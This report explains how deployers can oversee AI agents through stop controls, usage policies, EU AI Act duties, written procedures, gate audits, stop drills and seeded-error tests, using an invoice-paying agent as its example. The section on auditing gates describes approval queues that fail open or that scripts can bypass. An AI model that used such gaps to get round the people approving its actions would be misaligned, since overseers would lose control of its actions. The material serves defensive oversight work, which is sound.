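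A manager who judges stops by how they turned out will therefore criticise the clerk 49 times for doing the right thing. After two or three conversations like that, the clerk will start waiting for proof before stopping the system. Whoever reviews a stop should ask what the clerk knew at the time and whether it was a fair reason to worry.

The harm from stopping a system and the harm from letting it run both vary. Halting a system that monitors patients can be more dangerous than leaving a minor fault in it. The rule also favours making stops less disruptive, so that operators can justify acting on weaker suspicions. Toyota's factories do this with a cord that any worker can pull. The cord calls a team leader, and the line keeps moving to a fixed point, where it halts only if they haven't solved the problem. Workers can pull it often because most pulls cause very little disruption, and the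 line halts only where no job is half done. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a pause at the next point where no step is half done, which the clerk can lift after a phone call.

Some laws protect people who act on a reasonable fear. The EU's 1989 directive on safety at work requires employers to let workers take appropriate steps against serious and imminent danger when they can't reach their superior. Employers may not put them at a disadvantage for it, unless they acted carelessly or negligently. The directive concerns people's physical safety, so it would cover a technician who halts a robot but not a clerk who halts a payment run. Employers of clerks have to write the protection themselves. (The duty to provide a stop function in the first place is a separate legal matter.)

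A good-faith rule needs limits so that it doesn't protect a clerk who stops the agent just to go home early. The clerk should be able to name the concern behind the stop and should have reported the stop promptly. A clerk who stops the agent ten times a month over the same false alarm still meets that test, and the deployer should fix the alarm. A clerk who halts a database migration midway and damages the records is a harder case. An exception for carelessness could apply, but if the only available button halted everything at once, whoever designed the control is at fault. Employers should keep this exception narrow, because people who are unsure whether it applies to them will hesitate to stop the agent.

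Promising not to penalise operators for stopping a system may not be enough to make them do it. Many airlines promise not to penalise crews for going round, but crews still mostly land from unstable approaches. One likely reason is that nobody asks questions if the landing is normal. A deployer can change that by also reviewing cases where an operator saw a warning and let the system run, even when nothing went wrong.

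## How instructions for operators are written

Operators learn what to check, approve and stop mostly from documents. The clerk at the wholesaler may work under four of them, from three organisations.

| Document | Who writes it | What it might contain for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | The provider | "The agent often misreads handwritten delivery notes." |
| Usage policy | The laboratory that made the underlying model | A list of uses that need a human reviewer |
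| Internal procedure | The deployer | "Ring the supplier before approving a new account number." |
| On-screen warning | Usually the provider | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." |

Operators see the warning more often than any other document, but it is the least useful. It appears beside both right and wrong outputs, so it doesn't help an operator tell which kind they are looking at. It also doesn't explain which information is important or how to check it.

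The provider knows better than the wholesaler where its software tends to fail, but it doesn't know the clerk or whether the wholesaler's phone list is up to date. The wholesaler's internal procedure has to combine the provider's knowledge of the software with its own knowledge of the office, so forwarding the provider's manual isn't enough.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use another company's software built on Claude. If the invoice agent runs on Claude, the policy covers the clerk, who has probably never read it. Anthropic can limit or end the access of users who break the rules.

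These documents can also conflict. The provider's manual might recommend approving changes in batches of 50, while the wholesaler wants a phone call for each change. The deployer should settle such conflicts in advance and give the clerk one procedure to follow.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic and OpenAI both require human review of high-stakes uses, but Anthropic defines that review much more precisely. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, and that of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November.

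| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What needs review | Recommendations about individuals in 11 areas, such as medicine, credit and employment | Steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other important interests, in areas such as the 12 it lists |
| Who reviews | Someone with training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one | A human |
| What the review involves | The person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation and be able to change it | Not defined |
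| When | Before anyone delivers the advice or carries out the decision | Not defined |
| Telling the person affected | Required | Not part of this rule |
| Police and criminal justice decisions | Prohibited | Only with OpenAI's approval |

OpenAI has a separate rule that a licensed professional must have "appropriate involvement" when a tool gives tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence.

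The difference matters when a reviewer is in a hurry. Suppose a bank employee confirms 300 AI-generated loan refusals in an hour, or one every 12 seconds. The bank could argue that it has followed OpenAI's rule, because a human reviewed each refusal. It would have a harder time calling the review meaningful. But Anthropic doesn't define "meaningfully", and neither company can see how the employee reviews the refusals.

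Both companies have widened their rules as their products have changed. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" without human review. The newer text covers actions, including transactions and submissions. This suits agents better, because filing a benefit claim with the wrong income can do serious harm, though few people would call it a decision. For OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, *Using Operator in line with our policies* (Operator was an earlier name for the product) prohibits automated decisions in sensitive areas without "human involvement". This is looser than "human review", since the person who typed the request is arguably involved.

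A policy that Anthropic has since replaced required a qualified professional to review content before a business provided it to consumers. Anthropic's earlier *Usage Policy update* confirmed that the requirement covered only consumer-facing outputs, not dealings between businesses. Under that policy, a company that used Claude to rank its own job applicants could perhaps have argued that no consumer saw the output. That argument no longer works, because the new rule depends on whether the recommendation concerns an individual, and it specifically lists ranking candidates.

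One exclusion lets an insurer, where the law allows, have Claude approve and pay a claim in full without human review, but a person must review a decision to pay only part of it. This makes sense for a policy meant to protect individuals, since the insurer bears the cost of a wrong payment. Anthropic also exempts internal research and analysis that is not itself the final recommendation, which is harder to defend. In the company's own trial with analysts, the agent's leanings on earlier choices strongly predicted the final recommendations, so a qualified person who reviews only the recommendation may come too late to change much.

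Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also added controls for cases where Claude takes physical actions autonomously. If Claude operates a machine that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The machine must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic. The machine or a separate controller, not the model, must enforce limits on variables such as speed, pressure or dose. These are sound rules for a stop control, and they don't depend on the model complying.

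The wholesaler could let its agent send €18,400 to a new account unsupervised without clearly breaking either policy. Anthropic's policy excludes business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual, such as paying a paper company. OpenAI's policy might cover a payment on which a self-employed supplier's livelihood depends, but probably not an ordinary invoice.

### What the EU AI Act requires

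The EU AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and credit. Article 14(4) lists five things that the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to do. The right-hand column gives invented examples for software that ranks job applicants.

| Article 14(4) | What the operator must be able to do | Example |
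|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The recruiter knows that it misreads CVs with two columns |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter reads an application before looking at its score |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 82 is a ranking and not an 82% chance of success |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can interview someone the system ranked last |
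| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The recruiter can halt it before it emails rejections |

The provider must supply the system in a way that lets people do the things in this list "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider of the hiring software can add a button for interviewing a low-ranked candidate, but it can't prevent a manager from reprimanding recruiters who use it.

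Under *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

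The requirements for competence, training, authority and support each rule out a familiar failure. A recruiter who can't read a technical CV lacks competence for a technical post, however much training the provider offers. One who needs a director's signature to disagree with the software has little authority. Support is the vaguest of the four, but it should include enough time, which a recruiter with 400 applications to assess by Friday doesn't have.

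Companies often misjudge how much evidence of oversight they need. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person knows how to stop the system or has ever done so.

The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But national or EU law can waive this requirement for the police, border control and asylum authorities if legislators consider it disproportionate, even though a false match in a police search can send someone to jail.

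None of these duties applies yet. The rules for systems such as hiring software should have taken effect on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in its Official Journal, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended *Article 113* sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education and credit
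- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery

The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for the deployer's duties. The amendment changed when the oversight duties begin but not their core requirements. The European Commission marks no changes to Article 14 in its consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and a copy of that text in *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the wording of the duty to appoint competent people is also unchanged.

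Annex III does not list paying suppliers, so the wholesaler's agent is probably not high-risk, even after 2027. The five abilities are still a useful checklist, because a clerk who lacked any of them could not supervise the agent properly.

### From legal duties to working arrangements

A deployer can't expect much to change if it only gives a recruiter the text of Article 14, so regulators and standards bodies have begun to translate the article's duties into arrangements that a company can put in place.

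Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guideline that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. To counter automation bias, AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether staff notice. In its example, the software proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to notice it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, since a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake.

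AESIA also recommends that the system record both the action it proposed or took and the one the responsible person finally carried out. This takes little effort and lets a deployer see how often its operators disagree with the system. The guideline combines a means of immediate deactivation with a business continuity plan, so that work can go on while the system is off. Its list of documents for providers includes manuals that explain how to interrupt the system.

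The guideline's advice on approval is weaker. AESIA distinguishes a human "in the loop", who intervenes in every action, from a human "on the loop", who reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, "even if the volume of actions is high". This conflicts with the evidence on approval fatigue, since Anthropic's testers refused even fewer dangerous commands after answering many requests.

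Under AESIA's approach, a doctor validates each insulin dose before the patient receives it. That could work for a dose set once a week, but a modern pump may adjust insulin many times a day, and a doctor with 200 patients can't assess every adjustment. Anthropic's rules for physical actions would suit such a pump better because they require a maximum dose that the model can't change and a person who can stop the pump.

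AESIA wrote its guideline while companies waited for the European standard prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The standard was still a draft when AESIA revised the guideline in December 2025. Once the EU adopts such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it has met the legal requirements it covers. The standard's wording may then matter more in practice than that of Article 14, because most engineers will work from the standard.

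Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority addressed agents more directly in a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to require approval at chosen checkpoints, such as irreversible actions or behaviour outside an agent's usual pattern, rather than for every action. It also recommends that they train the people who approve, make requests easy to understand and check regularly that the oversight still works. Using checkpoints fits the evidence better than AESIA's preference for constant approval, but a wholesaler would still have to decide which of its agent's actions need approval and who answers the requests.

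### Can the law require awareness?

The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is the most unusual part of Article 14. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They also find the duty oddly narrow, because the Act mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that Article 14 makes the provider, and not the deployer, responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the manual, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect whether people over-rely on a system. They argue that courts could read a matching duty for deployers into Article 26, although it doesn't mention automation bias.

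Awareness is also hard to prove. Suppose a recruiter follows a bad recommendation to reject an applicant. The recruiter may have deferred to the software, or may have read the application and reached the same wrong conclusion. One decision isn't enough to tell which happened. A court could order an experiment with many decisions, but that would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material or check the time stamps for decisions made too quickly.

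Sometimes it isn't clear whether an output was wrong. In one example, a provider treats a selection as unfair if any group's success rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection is unfair under the provider's rule, though with so few applicants, selecting one more woman would have met the threshold. The deployer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such thresholds.

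Providers can easily comply on paper by adding a notice that people tend to over-rely on AI. Laux and Ruschemeier think this would fall short, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They want the European standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They think testing each oversight arrangement would be better still, but expect legislators to be reluctant to impose the cost.

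Laux and Ruschemeier also warn companies against relying on a human signature for legal protection. Under EU data protection law, people have a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's highest court held in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's final choice draws strongly on it. In their view, a company could therefore satisfy both articles of the AI Act and still have made an automated decision.

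### The objection that people can't do what policies expect

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares 41 policies that prescribe human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. It concludes that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies require. Worse, the policies can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, because everyone assumes that a person will catch its mistakes. The agency and the vendor can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

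Green did not measure how well officials performed under each of the 41 policies, so the finding depends on how closely the experiments resemble the officials' work. But later experiments with language models and agents had similar results. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training were still misled by planted errors, and most professional testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

But those results came from particular working conditions. The testers had little information beyond the request itself and no personal stake in the outcome. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who could look up a family's records, followed the software less often when it had miscalculated a score. A deployer can reasonably reply to Green that people do better when they have a well-defined task, enough time, outside evidence and the authority to refuse.

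The first of these has some experimental support. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen gave 307 people different instructions for labelling images. Those with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with vague standards, and extra pay for good work also helped. But labelling images is simpler than supervising an agent, and a clear rule is easier to write when the author already knows what every error looks like.

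Experience with surgical checklists suggests that a good document is not enough to improve outcomes. Haynes and colleagues (2009) reported that deaths among surgical patients fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had encouraged and later required checklists. Deaths there fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be due to chance. The first study had no control group, so it may have exaggerated the benefit. Staff in Ontario may also have filled in the checklist without changing much else.

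So the reply to Green is plausible but unproven for AI agents. Green rightly proposes that a public agency show that an algorithm is suitable and that evidence supports the planned oversight, then obtain public approval before using it. A private deployer doesn't need public approval to buy an invoice agent, but it can still ask for the evidence. To collect that evidence, it needs instructions precise enough that someone can tell whether the operator followed them.

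### How to write a step

Industries with dangerous equipment have long written instructions for operators. The US Department of Energy's *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (1992), intended for nuclear and other hazardous facilities, advises authors to write each step as a command, limit it to one action and put any condition first. A good step for an AI operator also names who acts, describes an observable result and covers what to do if it doesn't appear.

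| Weak wording | What can go wrong | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "New account numbers must be verified." | Two clerks each assume that the other has done it | "The clerk on duty rings the supplier." |
| "Release the payment, unless the account number is new." | The clerk clicks before reading the exception | "If the account number is new, hold the payment." |
| "Check the amount and the date and file the invoice." | After an interruption, nobody knows which parts are done | Three numbered steps |
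| "Make sure the agent has stopped." | The clerk accepts the agent's message that it has stopped | "Check that the ledger lists the agent as logged out." |
| "Ring the supplier." | Nobody answers, and the payment is due today | "Ring the supplier. If nobody answers, refuse the change for today." |

The Energy Department's guide similarly advises authors to place a warning just before the step it concerns, so that the reader sees it in time, and not to hide an action inside it. A sentence such as "Warning: deleted records cannot be recovered, so make a backup first" hides an action. A reader who skips warnings will miss the backup, which should be a numbered step.

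The result of a step is often the hardest part to write. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where a reviewer can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from a gate that can prevent the action. A step that ends when the clerk writes "refused" in a spreadsheet can hide this difference, because the agent may still save the new account number. The result should be something in the ledger itself, such as a request marked "refused" and an unchanged account number.

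A procedure can be too detailed. If the wholesaler wrote a step for every possible fault, the procedure might run to 60 pages, and the clerk would stop reading it. People can also follow the wording of a precise rule but miss its purpose, as the police did when they supported a facial recognition match with a witness who had only seen the same video. It helps to state the purpose in one sentence and to let operators stop for reasons that aren't listed.

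### Rewriting "review outputs carefully"

Suppose the wholesaler's current procedure tells the clerk to "review outputs carefully". No manager could establish whether the clerk had done so, because "carefully" describes a state of mind. The instruction also doesn't specify which outputs to review or what to compare them with. For the invoices that the agent matches to orders each day, it could become:

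1. At 3 p.m., the clerk opens the ledger's list of invoices matched since the previous check.
2. The clerk presses "select ten at random".
3. For each invoice, the clerk opens the original order and compares the quantity.
4. The clerk compares the price.
5. The clerk marks the invoice "agrees" or "differs".
6. If two or more invoices differ, the clerk rings the finance director before releasing any payment.

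A new employee could follow these steps, and the ledger would show the next morning whether someone had followed them. The director could also add a wrong invoice to the list and see what the clerk marks.

The rewritten version also shows the limits of the check. The agent handles about 600 invoices a month, and ten checks on each of 20 working days cover 200 of them. If the agent gets 1% wrong, the clerk will open about two of the six invoices with errors each month. Errors probably went unnoticed under the old wording too, since nobody reads 600 invoices carefully, but the director didn't know that. Now the director can decide whether to accept the risk or pay for more checks.

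### A specimen procedure

The following page is for the clerk who supervises the invoice agent. It assumes that the ledger and the bank enforce the gates in steps 4 and 7, and that the stop button also disables the agent's logins.

**Supervising the invoice agent**

*Purpose:* to keep money from going to the wrong account or going out twice.

*Responsible:* the finance director, or the head of purchasing when the director is away.

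The clerk may stop the agent over any honest concern without asking anyone first, and will not be penalised. It is acceptable for a payment to be late as a result.

| Step | When | Who does what | Done when | If not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent proposes a new account number | The clerk opens the supplier's record in the ledger | It shows a phone number that is at least three months old | Refuse the change and tell the director |
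| 2 | The clerk has the phone number | The clerk rings it | The supplier answers | Refuse for today and ring again tomorrow |
| 3 | The supplier answers | The clerk asks for the account number without reading out the proposed one | The two numbers match | Refuse the change and tell the director at once |
| 4 | The numbers match | The clerk approves this change only | The ledger shows the clerk's name and the time | Ring the administrator |
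| 5 | Payments to one supplier reach €2,000 in a week | The clerk compares each invoice with its order and delivery note | All amounts agree | Refuse the payment and ring the supplier |
| 6 | The amounts agree | The clerk searches the bank's records for each invoice number | No earlier payment appears | Refuse the payment and tell the director |
| 7 | No earlier payment appears | The clerk releases the payment | The bank lists it once | Ring the bank |
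| 8 | 3 p.m. every working day | The clerk compares ten random invoices with their orders | No more than one differs | Ring the director before releasing any payment |
| 9 | Two account numbers have changed without a call, or the clerk has another serious concern | The clerk presses the stop button | The ledger and the bank list the agent as logged out | Ring the administrator to disable its logins |
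| 10 | The agent has stopped | The clerk cancels all transfers waiting at the bank | No transfer is waiting | Ring the bank's emergency line |
| 11 | The clerk has dealt with the transfers | The clerk rings the director | The director answers within 15 minutes | Ring the head of purchasing |
| 12 | The director knows of the stop | The administrator copies the trace and the ledger's history | The copies open on another computer | Keep the agent off and ring the provider |
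| 13 | Staff have fixed the cause and corrected the records | The director signs the restart form | The form names the cause and the fix | Keep the agent off |

Steps 1 to 7 take the clerk about seven hours a month, at ten minutes for each bank change or large payment. Step 8 adds nearly seven more if each invoice in the daily sample takes two minutes. A director who can't spare 14 hours of the clerk's time a month should reduce the sample openly, so that the clerk doesn't have to decide which steps to skip.

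Step 1 requires an old phone number because a thief may know that the clerk will ring. The thief could send notice of a new phone number in March and a new account number in April. A clerk who then rang "the number on file" would reach the thief, who would confirm the change. The three-month wait slows this fraud and gives the real supplier time to complain about a missed call or letter.

The same step will sometimes stop an honest supplier. If a firm began trading with the wholesaler six weeks ago, its phone number on file isn't old enough, so the clerk must refuse its request to change banks and tell the director. The director can then ring the person who signed the contract, using the number in the signed copy.

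## How procedures and operators are tested

The specimen procedure for the invoice agent looks workable, but the wholesaler can't know whether it works until somebody tries it. The director needs answers to three questions, each of which requires a different kind of test.

| Question | Test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Can people follow the procedure? | Usability test | A clerk does a step wrongly or leaves it out |
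| Does the mechanism work? | Gate audit and stop drill | A refused action happens anyway, or the agent keeps running |
| Do operators catch errors in daily use? | Seeded errors | A planted error gets through |

A good result on one question is weak evidence about the others. A clerk may follow every step of the procedure even though the approval gate fails to block anything. A working gate also doesn't help if the clerk approves every request.

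### Can people follow the procedure?

In a usability test, people who resemble the intended users carry out realistic tasks while an observer notes where they go wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends such tests for medical devices whose misuse could cause serious harm. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) sets a general minimum of 15 participants from each distinct user group. The agency revised the guidance in August 2026, but Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that its core expectations are unchanged.

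If a problem affects a share *q* of users, the chance that it shows up at least once among *n* of them is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If a problem affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 15 test users will encounter it is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%. If it affects one user in 50, the chance is only 26%. So a 15-person test that finds no problems is good evidence that there are no common ones, but it could easily have missed a rare one.

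The FDA points out that such formulas assume every user is equally likely to meet a given problem, which is never true. It relies instead on an experiment in which 60 people used the same software. Samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. Samples of five found 86% on average, but one found only 55%. Both averages are higher than 79%, presumably because many of the problems were common, and another product could have a different mix.

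The wholesaler doesn't have the 15 clerks it would need to meet the FDA's standard. It would also need 15 administrators and 15 directors, because they carry out different steps. The provider could recruit these people from among its customers. It is still well worth an afternoon for the wholesaler to have three people from other departments try the clerk's steps. Three people have only a 27% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in ten, but an 88% chance of revealing one that affects half of users.

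The test should use the final wording and the real screens, with a colleague playing the supplier on the phone. The FDA advises against using the manufacturer's own employees as participants, and the procedure's author is a similarly poor choice. Participants shouldn't think aloud as they work, because people don't do that on the job. The test also shouldn't immediately follow training. The FDA suggests waiting an hour in some cases and a day or more in others, to allow for forgetting.

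The observer records mistakes and "close calls", such as when a clerk starts reading the proposed account number to the supplier and then stops. An interview afterwards can explain why something went wrong, but it can't replace the observation because people often don't notice their own mistakes.

Sometimes people understand a step and skip it anyway. In one of the FDA's illustrations, several people testing a blood glucose meter read the warning about infection but didn't disinfect the finger first, because "that's just not how I do it." The FDA would accept the remaining risk, since changing the meter would probably not help and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk. When a clerk skips the phone call for the same reason, the wholesaler has less cause to accept the risk, because it can change the software. The ledger could require the clerk to type in the account number the supplier gives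 over the phone, and unlock the approval button only if that number matches the proposed one.

Other mistakes come from the test itself. For example, a clerk might not bother to ring a supplier who is obviously invented. The FDA lets manufacturers set such results aside as "test artifacts", but considers a long list of them a sign that the test was too unrealistic.

### Auditing a gate

Testing a gate takes fewer people and gives clearer answers. If one refused payment goes through, the gate has failed.

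Jarmak describes an audit of this kind for coding agents. The tester works in a contained copy of the system, so that a failed test doesn't cause a real incident, and then tries to defeat the gate. For the invoice agent, the audit could include these tests:

| What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Refuses a new account number, then tries to save it with the import tool and a database command | The old number stays in the ledger |
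| Approves a payment of €1,840, then changes it to €18,400 | The ledger asks for approval again |
| Leaves a request unanswered | The action doesn't happen |
| Reuses last month's approval | The ledger rejects it |
| Switches off the program that checks approvals | Nothing goes through |

The last test is often left out. A gate "fails open" if it stops blocking actions when part of it breaks. Everything then seems to run smoothly, so nobody has a reason to check the gate.

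Jarmak's own approval queue, built to reserve certain decisions for people, failed the audit. When some components were missing, scripts could bypass the step that should have waited for a person. The software also didn't validate the commands it assembled, which made it less certain that the computer ran what the person had reviewed. Another of Jarmak's controls was supposed to prevent an agent from changing code until it had reproduced the fault, but the control didn't enforce this when a program it needed was missing. These failures show that a careful designer can see a gate working and still be wrong about it, though two cases from one engineer's systems can't establish how common the problem is.

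The hardest part is finding every path to the action. A good start is to list all the agent's logins and what each can change, then attempt the refused action with each one. The tester should use the agent's logins because an administrator's have different permissions. For the same reason, the clerk should press the "refuse" button, as a test by an administrator doesn't show whether it works for the clerk.

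Jarmak also recommends asking reviewers which risk they think they are checking for. The clerk may think the gate is meant to catch wrong amounts, while the director relies on it to catch forged account numbers. Every test in the table could succeed without revealing this mismatch.

An audit covers only the paths the tester thought of and the version of the software that was running. The wholesaler should repeat the audit whenever the provider updates the agent or anyone gives it a new tool.

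### Running a timed stop drill

A stop drill should begin while the agent is busy, ideally halfway through a run of payments, because an idle agent is easy to stop safely. The drill ends when the system is in a safe state, which for the invoice agent means that the ledger and the bank list it as logged out, no transfer is waiting, and the clerk has identified any payment that was only half recorded.

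Suppose the director arranges for the agent to start overwriting the account numbers of dummy suppliers at 10:00, one every four minutes. No payment can reach these suppliers. The clerk notices at 10:22 and presses the stop button at 10:31. The agent's last action is at 10:32, and the clerk confirms the safe state at 10:55. The agent overwrote about eight numbers, most of them before the clerk noticed.

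If the director had announced the drill, the clerk would have been watching for the fault, and the 22 minutes would have fallen to almost zero. An announced drill can still teach people where the button is, but only an unannounced one measures how long they take to notice a problem.

The conditions should vary between drills. In one, the administrator who can disable the agent's logins might be on holiday. In others, the clerk might be away from the desk with only a phone, or the agent's program might have frozen and not respond to the stop button. Jarmak suggests recording failed stops, late interventions and the time lost before someone with real control gets involved. The drill should also include paying one supplier by hand, since the office may have to pay suppliers this way for days while the agent is off.

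### Seeded errors at airport security

A deployer can measure whether operators catch errors in daily use by placing known errors among the real outputs and counting how many the operators find. Airports have long done this with a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of about 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag.

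In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these projected threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To check whether the scores reflected the ability to find real threats, they compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

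However, screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected threats. The scores are therefore useful for comparing people or periods, but a screener who finds 90% of the projected threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

The airport data can't show whether the projected threats made screeners better at their job, because no comparison group worked without them. Laboratory evidence suggests that they could. For *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked students to search for rare letters among similar ones. In some sessions they added extra pictures that always contained a target, and told the students afterwards where it was. In one experiment, this raised the share of ordinary targets that students found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant change in false alarms.

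When students had to look for both a T and an O, but the extra pictures only ever showed one of them, they got better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. If the same holds for office work, seeding misread digits will not help a clerk notice a forged invoice.

The extra pictures were also far more common than the airport's projected threats. They raised the share of pictures with a target from 10% to 25% in the first experiment, while the airport added a threat to about 3% of bags, so the benefit at an airport could be much smaller.

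### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and approval rate

An operator who rejects every output has a catch rate of 100%, so a catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the operator rejects.

Signal detection theory uses the two rates to calculate an operator's sensitivity and criterion. Let *z* convert a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

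sensitivity *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)].

An operator with a higher *d′* is better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, whereas a higher *c* means only that the operator approves more readily.

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Clerk B | 95% | 20% | 2.5 | −0.4 |
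| Clerk C | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 |

Clerk B catches more errors than clerk A because B rejects more outputs of every kind, not because B is better at recognising errors. Clerk C catches as many errors as A, but only by also rejecting two in five good outputs.

Whether A's or B's criterion is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Among 10,000 invoices of which 1% are wrong, B catches 15 more errors than A but raises 1,485 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra error caught. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to resolve, catching each extra error takes more than 16 hours of work. That is worthwhile if the error would send €18,400 to a thief, but not if it is a misspelt street name. The director can ask a clerk to be more or less suspicious depending on the stakes, but raising *d′* requires better evidence or more time.

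An approval rate measures neither quantity, since two clerks who each approve 90 of 100 changes can catch very different numbers of errors. Jarmak also points out that a reviewer may correct every database query before approving it. The approval rate is then 100%, although the agent would have made a mistake every time if left alone.

False alarms are harder to count than catches, because somebody has to know which of the ordinary outputs were right. They were also hard to count in the airport system that Buser and colleagues studied, which recorded only the total number of bags that screeners had rejected. Many of those bags contained ordinary breaches such as oversized liquids. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers by giving them a clean copy of each paper as well as three copies with planted errors, and used the clean copy to count false alarms.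 The wholesaler could do the same by adding a few invoices that two people have already checked.

### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose the director plants 20 errors over a few months and the clerk catches 16. The catch rate in the test is 80%, but another 20 errors might have given a different result. A common way to calculate the range of plausible rates is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *p* in *n* trials, its 95% limits are

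[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| Errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 76% to 84% |

If the clerk catches 16 of 20 errors, the director can be fairly sure that the clerk catches more than half of such errors, but can't tell whether the clerk misses one in ten or four in ten. Except in the smallest tests, halving the width of the uncertainty interval takes about four times as many errors. At two errors a week, a test with 20 errors takes ten weeks, and one with 100 takes nearly a year.

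These numbers make it hard to judge individuals. If one clerk catches 16 of 20 and a colleague catches 12, the difference could easily be due to chance. Buser and colleagues found this problem even at airports, where they measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups, took about 100 projected threats per screener while the images were still fairly difficult. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. By the last half-year of the study, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 projected threats per screener, more than any screener had seen in that time.

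A small deployer should therefore pool the results of all its clerks and use them to judge the procedure. The kinds of errors that got through are often more informative than the number. If the clerk's four misses were all invoices that the company had already paid, the director knows what to fix without waiting for a more precise estimate of the miss rate.

### What weakens these tests

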